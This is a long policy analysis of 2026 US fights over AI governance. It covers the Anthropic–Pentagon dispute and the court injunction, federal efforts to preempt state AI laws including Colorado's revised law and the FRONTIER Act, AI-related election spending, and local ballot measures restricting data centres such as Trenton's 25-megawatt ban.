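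So competition did make the refusal largely ineffective at keeping AI out of those two uses, but the refusal still gave Anthropic some leverage. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude and kept negotiating after declaring the company a threat. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos. A supplier with a clearly better product is hard to shut out completely, at least until its rivals catch up.

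The government's power as a customer also had limits. Losing the Pentagon's business did not ruin Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November with one designation still in force. The order to contractors did threaten the company's survival, but Lin had blocked it in March, before its full effects were felt. Without her injunction, Anthropic might have had to give in long before any court reached a final decision. Her role counts against the prediction that nobody else would have a real say in the outcome of a clash between a lab and a government.

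### What Congress has done

The courts decided only how the government may treat a supplier that refuses. Neither court had to rule on whether the military may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale or to kill without a human decision. Outsiders could do little more than file briefs. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including retired military officers and Catholic theologians, and one supporting the government.

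Section 3252 gives Congress a formal role by requiring the defence secretary to explain to several committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more. An anonymous *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* says four senators, Roger Wicker, Jack Reed, Mitch McConnell and Chris Coons, wrote to urge the Pentagon to resolve the dispute. They are the senior Republicans and Democrats on the Senate panels that oversee the Pentagon and its budget, so Hegseth had reason to read the letter, but he didn't have to act on it.

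A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, so the labs would not each have to refuse. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can change that directive without asking Congress.

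## Washington and the states: which government may regulate AI

Congress has not passed a general law on civilian uses of AI, so most American rules written specifically for AI come from the states. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried repeatedly to override those rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts of the past year. None is a statute, which severely limits what they can do.

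### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. In the United States, it rests on a clause of the Constitution that makes the Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress supreme over state law. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing in a statute that states may not regulate something. Courts can also find that a statute preempts state law by implication, for instance because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

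Suppose Congress required AI companies to report serious accidents within 72 hours and a state required them to report within 24. A company that reported within 24 hours would obey both, so the state rule would probably survive unless Congress had expressly ruled it out.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It cannot by itself void a state law, because it is not an act of Congress. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's judgment about 51 Mexican prisoners, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because Congress had never made such judgments binding on the states.

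Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only with powers Congress has given them. A president who wants to get rid of a state AI law without Congress therefore has to show that an existing statute or part of the Constitution forbids it.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass a ban, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders considered adding one to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

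Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 discordant" state standards and gives federal officials several tasks:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must list "onerous" state laws and make the states on the list ineligible for part of the federal broadband programme's money, as far as the law allows.
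- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states that won't agree to stop enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that alter AI models' "truthful outputs".
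- The president's advisers must draft a preemption bill, but it may not touch otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right about formal authority, but the funding conditions could still give the president some real authority. A governor who stood to lose $200 million for rural internet might stop enforcing a law that no court had struck down. States could challenge such conditions in court, because the power to set them belongs to Congress, but a governor might need the money before the case was decided.

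The FTC published its proposed statement in July 2026. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, the FTC argues that companies deceive customers when they sell an AI system as accurate but quietly adjust its answers to even out results between, say, men and women. The FTC considers this deceptive even if a company made the adjustment to comply with state law, and concludes that a state law requiring it is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

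The weak point is the word "quietly", because a company that told its customers about the adjustment could presumably obey both laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also objected that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the policy would have the commission judge which AI answers are accurate enough. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

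### Colorado's law, before and after

The executive order and the FTC both single out Colorado's AI law. Legislators passed it in 2024 as Senate Bill 205, the country's first comprehensive law on algorithmic discrimination. It covered AI systems used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care, insurance and education.

The table uses the example of a Denver landlord who scores people applying for flats with software. It follows McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* and compares the landlord's main duties under Senate Bill 205 with those under the law that replaced it in May 2026.

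| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discriminatory results from the software | Yes | No |
| Assess the software's impact in detail | Yes | No |
| Tell applicants that software is involved | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a rejection | Main reasons, data sources and how much the software contributed | Plain description of the software's role, within 30 days |
| Let applicants correct data and ask for human review | Yes | Yes |
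| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

Older housing laws still forbid the landlord to discriminate, with or without software. But an applicant would now have to discover the discrimination herself, whereas the 2024 law required the landlord to look for it. For the first three years, the state must also give the landlord 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed it by five months. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it. xAI argued that the Constitution protects an AI model as a form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April.

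The executive order led the Justice Department to challenge Colorado's law but did not supply a legal argument against it. The department therefore argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not that the order had displaced it. It objected both to the law's duty to prevent unintentional differences between groups and to its exemption for some discrimination meant to increase diversity. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains that, on the department's reading, the law made developers discriminate in some cases and let them do so in others.

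xAI and Colorado's attorney general had agreed on the terms of the federal court's order of 27 April, although McDermott's headline that the court "blocks" the law makes the order sound like a defeat for the state. xAI would wait to ask for an injunction until Colorado had adopted final rules for either the 2024 law or a replacement. The state would not enforce the 2024 law until 14 days after a ruling on that request. No judge has yet ruled on whether either version is constitutional.

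The replacement passed the state House by 57 votes to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge it too. The equal protection claim should be harder to win, because Colorado has dropped the duty that the department attacked. A free speech claim could survive, since companies must still give notices and write documentation.

Most of the argument has since moved to the rules that the attorney general must finish by 1 January. The October draft presumes that software "materially influenced" a decision if someone reviewed the software's output and the decision matched that output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A letting manager who studies 100 applications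 and independently reaches the same result as the software on 90 of them would have to rebut the presumption 90 times.

But a manager who glances at the score and signs would produce the same 90 matches, and only the landlord has the records needed to tell the two managers apart. The draft lets the landlord rebut the presumption by showing that the manager reviewed substantial information independently. Putting the burden of proof on the landlord is sensible, although it creates a lot of paperwork. The Chamber also wants at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. EPIC and two other consumer groups have asked for stronger rules.

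### What a federal law would leave to the states

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

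The draft would still let states regulate AI products once they are in use and apply general laws to them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives the example of state laws on companion chatbots, which would remain in force. The draft would probably override a state rule on how a lab must test a model before release.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, meaning it would replace them. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would give the states something in exchange. It included federal requirements for transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent checks of developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, up from about $15 million.

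In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for businesses that use AI, such as the Illinois law that requires employers to disclose that use to workers. They could also protect children and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

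The bill would also limit federal officials. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had no such procedure when the government cut off access to its models in June. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's process would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

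LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no further action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for a version with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further.

If federal law sets a floor that states may exceed, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires companies to report any serious cyberattack by an AI model within 72 hours, while a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only if someone dies. The state's rule sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents. Either a court would have to choose between them, or companies would have to follow both, which is the main thing the industry wants a federal law to prevent.

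### What different rules cost

The case for uniform rules is strongest for small companies. Suppose that complying with any AI law costs $300,000 in work that a company can reuse everywhere, such as documenting its system, and that each state adds $20,000 for local lawyers and forms. If 20 states have laws, the company pays

$300,000 + 20 × $20,000 = $700,000

while a single national law would cost it $320,000. The extra $380,000 is 7.6 per cent of revenue for a start-up that takes in $5 million a year, and less than 0.01 per cent for a company that takes in $5 billion.

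These numbers are invented because good ones for AI are scarce. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no numerical estimate of its rules' cost. The best-known estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. By 2025 only about 20 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, and many had copied one another, so the real cost is probably much lower.

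The argument from small companies also fits some AI laws much better than others. Colorado's law affects ordinary landlords and lenders. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who can easily afford the lawyers. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. California gives these developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a lab that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. State laws could still conflict if, for example, one required companies to test for racial bias and another barred them from collecting data on race. Congress could preempt conflicting laws like these without stopping states from regulating AI development altogether.

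There is little evidence yet on what state AI laws achieve. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so it changed nothing for applicants. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026, but most leading labs had already published something similar voluntarily. The main difference is that a lab now risks a fine of up to $1 million if it ignores its own framework.

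### Experiments and large states

Supporters of state regulation argue that states can try different rules and correct their mistakes. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents Colorado's new law as such a correction, but EPIC thinks the state gave up many important requirements for safety and testing. Polis had set up the group that recommended the changes months before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not start the revision, though it may have helped push the bill through in less than two weeks.

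Colorado also revised its law before anyone had tried it, so legislators were responding to predictions and pressure rather than results. Even so, the state took two years to replace a law that its governor had doubts about. Congress is often much slower. The main federal statute on the privacy of electronic communications dates from 1986. If Congress set a poor national standard for AI and barred states from improving on it, the standard could stay in place for a long time.

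Some state experiments with AI regulation also affect people far outside the state. Labs don't build a separate model for California, so a California rule on how they train or test models may in practice apply everywhere. About 88 per cent of Americans live outside California and cannot vote for its legislators. The executive order claims that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate beyond state borders.

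That claim became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all of the pork came from other states, but the Court found that this alone did not make the law unconstitutional. The political objection that Californians are choosing rules for people in other states remains. A federal standard would answer it by giving every American a representative in the decision. Preemption without a federal standard would not, because AI companies would then choose the rules.

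Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, seemed comfortable in September with letting AI labs decide whether to slow down. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), adding that they didn't need the government to tell them. Supporters of preemption can also argue that laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination would still apply, but those laws mostly work after someone has been harmed and knows the cause. An applicant in Denver, for example, is unlikely to sue over a score if she never learns that software scored her.

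Dividing the work roughly as the FRONTIER Act does makes sense. A federal agency can employ people who understand frontier models, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. States already regulate landlords, schools and insurers, and a bad rule about scoring tenants in Colorado does little harm in Ohio. But the division protects people only if the federal duties exist, so Congress should not preempt state duties before its own are in place.

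### Election money and the new Congress

AI companies and their critics also spent money to influence the election of the legislators who will decide which government may regulate AI. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours one national framework over state rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed about $65 million to state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards and opposes preemption that would weaken them.

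These figures are early donations and pledges, not final spending, but they show how much more money the industry's side had at the start. The industry does not seem to have got much for its money. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November and the pro-safety groups did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many candidates would have won or lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

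Campaign money can influence legislators without changing the outcome of any election. A state senator who expects a committee to spend $2 million against her may drop an AI bill before anyone votes on it. Nobody can tell from election results how often that happens. Anthropic, a frontier lab, also donated a good part of the safety side's money, so the contest is not simply between industry and the public.

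Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that this divided government will produce a light national law. A deal is possible, since senators from both parties, including the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill in September, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

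If they fail, state laws remain in force. This gives Democrats who like those laws a good bargaining position, since they can wait, while companies that want uniform rules need a statute. But the administration doesn't need a new act of Congress to keep suing states and trying to put conditions on grants.

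## Data centre votes: what local communities can refuse

In the 2026 midterms, Americans elected a Congress that may regulate AI. Voters in dozens of towns also voted directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models.

### Forty results out of 41

Voters went against data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures held on 3 November, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The measures were spread over ten states, which *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also lists. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives the number of states as thirteen, but it links to Ballotpedia's page for the whole year, which includes votes on other dates.

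| What the measure proposed | Result | Number | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Passed | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Ban on large data centres only, or with narrow exceptions | Passed | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | Passed | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules | Passed | 2 | Ohio |
| Public vote before certain projects | Passed | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers | Passed | 1 | Ohio |
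| Advisory statement against data centres | Passed | 2 | Illinois |
| Advisory statement in favour | Failed | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning or approving land for data centres | Failed | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | Failed | 1 | Ohio |
| Review of certain developments | Failed | 1 | North Dakota |

The vote on the review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only one whose result favoured data centres. Nine of the other 40 votes were advisory, so officials may ignore them.

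The results also overstate national opposition. Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, and people organise those where they are already angry. But voters rejected measures that officials wanted too. In Wilmington, Ohio, city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels of land, and roughly 80 per cent voted against each rezoning, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. A University of Massachusetts poll, cited in Whalen's (2026) *Voters across the country reject data centers*, found that only 11 per cent of Americans would support an AI data centre in their own community.

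### How Trenton banned large data centres

In July 2026, five residents of Trenton, a small city in south-western Ohio, filed a petition to add a section to the city's charter, its basic law. The section would prohibit the construction of data centres over 25 megawatts within city limits. Twenty-five megawatts is about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes use on average. According to MultiState, many developers of AI data centres want to build ones larger than this, so the limit would mostly affect them and not smaller computer rooms.

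The residents collected 464 signatures, and the county board of elections found 336 of them valid. The charter required signatures from "ten percent of the electors", and the Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026) sets out the two readings of that phrase:

- The city council counted everyone registered to vote. Ten per cent of 8,197 people is 820 signatures, so the petition failed.
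- The residents counted only those who had voted in the last municipal election. Ten per cent of 1,277 people is 128 signatures, so the petition passed easily.

The council rejected the petition by 4 votes to 3, according to WCPO. The residents went to the state supreme court three days later. A company that was already building a data centre in Trenton joined the case on the council's side, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce filed a brief in support. On 1 September all seven justices ruled for the residents, because the court had settled the same question in 1996.

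The court ordered the council to hold a vote 60 to 120 days after passing the necessary ordinance, but didn't require it to be on the day of the midterms. The council passed the ordinance on 3 September (WVXU, 2026), 61 days before the midterms. If it had waited two more days, the question would have gone to a separate election, probably with far fewer voters.

The amendment passed by 80 per cent to 20 (Knobel 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). It blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres of neighbouring land for an Amazon data centre (Nissley 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*). Its effect on the project already under construction is less clear. The developer, Prologis, sued the city in federal court within ten days, arguing that the ban is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a project that already has its permits. Construction has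 continued (Knobel 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). The permit argument looks like the stronger of the two, since Ohio courts have generally protected owners who applied under the old rules.

The city is the defendant in the lawsuit, so a council that tried to keep the ban off the ballot now has to defend it. On 19 November a group of residents asked to join the case because, in their lawyers' words, the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley (2026), in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). If the judge refuses their request, the city could settle on terms that most of its voters would reject.

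Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes a similar case that year in another city, where officials said they "largely agree" with the business groups suing to stop a referendum. The judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court could invalidate the result.

### Local powers and who can overrule them

Local governments usually control building through zoning. They divide their land into districts and decide what owners may build in each, so a data centre on farmland usually needs permission to change the land's use. A council can refuse, but it can change its mind later.

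Voters can sometimes overturn a council's decision in a referendum. In Ashville, Ohio, they rejected the terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the data centre company EdgeConneX. Referendums depend on officials passing petitions along, and one village official in Pickaway County did so only after the state supreme court intervened. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026) explains that the court told the county to treat the petition as on time because the official had caused the delay.

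A moratorium is a pause, usually to give a town time to write rules. It is easier to win than a ban but leaves the final decision to whoever writes the rules. A charter amendment lasts longer, because an Ohio council cannot repeal one without another public vote. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by 2 to 1 and also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data centre a year earlier.

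None of these measures binds the state. In November 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, within city limits. Six months later the Texas legislature barred cities from passing such bans, and Denton repealed its own. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 2015 that a state drilling law overrode one city's drilling rules. Ohio legislators could try to override local data centre measures in the same way, although few would want to defend that to the 80 per cent in Trenton.

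States can go further than towns. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) counted at least 11 states considering construction pauses that spring. Maine's governor vetoed one, but Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Maine and Georgia have both called for pauses.

In Ohio, the campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution in 2027 to ban data centres over 25 megawatts. The legislature could not reverse the amendment on its own. The group would have needed 413,488 signatures to get on the 2026 ballot. It will need more for 2027, because the requirement rises by 10,000 signatures for every extra 100,000 votes cast for governor, and turnout in 2026 set a record (Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*). A similar turnout-based rule helped five people in Trenton, where hardly anyone had voted.

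Federal agencies do not normally decide where a private company may build, but local zoning generally does not apply on federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres.

### Elections for control of electricity

A town that refuses a data centre can still help pay for one built nearby, because data centres share power plants and transmission lines with other customers. A state utility commission usually decides which plants a regulated power company may build and how much each group of customers pays.

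Suppose a power company with 2.5 million household customers builds plants to supply new data centres, and the plants cost $250 million a year to pay off. If the utility commission spreads that cost evenly over the households, each pays $100 a year. If it charges the data centres instead, households pay nothing unless the data centres close before the plants are paid off. The commission can reduce that risk by requiring the data centres to sign long contracts with minimum payments.

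Georgia elects its five commissioners. Republicans had controlled the commission for decades when Democrats won two seats in special elections in 2025, after campaigns about rising bills. Democrats won a third seat in November 2026, giving them their first majority since 1996, according to Ruddock. Fortune (2025) cautioned after the first two wins that no exit polls showed whether data centres had influenced people's votes.

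The new majority can change who pays, but it inherits large commitments. In December 2025, when the first two Democrats had been elected but had not yet taken office, the old commission approved about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity, mostly for data centres and 400 times Trenton's limit. Winning one commission seat may give voters more influence over their bills than a local ban, but only if they win it before the commission approves the plants.

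### Cancelled, delayed or moved

Some refusals stop projects. The Ohio towns of Oregon, Defiance and Upper Sandusky passed limits in November, and local officials say these have already ended one significant project, according to WBNOWQCT's *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86 per cent to 14. The ban affected at least one project that was nearly ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

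The best-known national figures are older and come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. People often quote the $64 billion total as though all of it had been cancelled. Even the $18 billion is the announced value of projects that each failed at one site, and some of that money may since have gone to other sites.

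A city's refusal may not force a developer to move a project. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer redesigned the cooling system to need much less water and pursued the project on the same land under county rules. That December the state's utility commission approved its electricity contract. The council's refusal led to a change in the design, but it also gave up any control over the rest of the project. Something similar could happen on the 600 acres outside Trenton, because the ban applies only inside the city.

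Nobody keeps a reliable count of projects that moved. Developers often use code names and confidentiality agreements, so outsiders may not recognise a project that reappears in another county. Linking a data centre abroad to an American town's refusal is even harder, because companies build abroad for many other reasons, such as cheap power.

Neighbouring towns seem to expect projects to move. Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that three cities near Monterey Park had adopted moratoriums and that a fourth, Alhambra, had banned data centres in its zoning code. If enough places do this, companies will start to run short of good sites. A single refusal affects a large company little, but a statewide ban in Ohio, which already has about 200 data centres, would affect it much more.

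These votes complicate the argument that authority over adapting to AI is concentrated. Trenton's residents used a petition and a vote to block the annexation and keep Amazon's data centre out of the city. But Amazon had plenty of other sites, so residents gained little power to bargain with it and could not make it change how it builds data centres in general.

### Who pays and who benefits

Residents near a data centre may have to live with its noise, its demand for water and the loss of farmland. Their power bills may also rise, although so can those of people many miles away. Most of the benefit goes to the company's customers, who can be anywhere. This imbalance is a good reason to give local people a say.

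Supporters answer that data centres bring jobs, investment and property tax (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), often to regions that have had little growth. Loudoun County in Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world and collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them, which helps keep taxes on homes down. A town that refuses a data centre may have to find other money for its schools.

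States and cities often attract data centres by waiving taxes, and Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption is approaching $3.3 billion. In the Ohio village of Perry, more than 87 per cent of voters backed a rule that data centre developers who accept tax incentives must take out a bond, a kind of insurance policy, to guarantee the local tax revenue they promise. That seems more sensible than a ban for a place that wants the revenue but doubts that developers will deliver it.

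Refusals may also push data centres towards places with less power to refuse. Mahoney reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour, and traces much of today's opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from a site belonging to Elon Musk's xAI. Trenton's campaigners had lawyers, a state constitution that let them petition, and help from Conserve Ohio, which worked with many towns on ballot wording. A poor county without those advantages could end up with the project that Trenton rejected. A statewide rule on noise, water and electricity costs would protect that county better than a series of local bans, if legislators were willing to pass one.

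### A say over the building, not the computing

Trenton's limit is in megawatts, so it applies equally to a data centre that trains AI models and one that stores hospital records. If Prologis finishes its building, the company that uses it can change what it runs there without asking the city. If a court stops construction, the same work can run in Virginia. An employer can replace a customer service agent in Trenton with a chatbot no matter where the chatbot's computers are.

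Residents may not know who will use the computers. In Upper Sandusky, Smartland Energy proposed a gas-fired power plant that would sell electricity to a data centre next door, but stressed that it "would not build, own or run" the data centre. The town could have bargained with Smartland about the plant's noise or emissions, but not about which AI models the data centre's eventual user would train or sell, because Smartland had no control over that.

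A town could in principle permit a data centre only for certain kinds of computing, but it would have to check what thousands of chips were doing. The owner would resist this, and few towns could manage it. A state or national limit on construction might slow AI development by making computing scarcer, but it would slow work on tumour diagnosis as well as on call centre automation.

The University of Michigan wants to build a data centre in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some residents object partly because of how the computers could be used, since the laboratory works on nuclear weapons. But the township cannot simply refuse permission to build, because the university is a state institution and largely exempt from local zoning.
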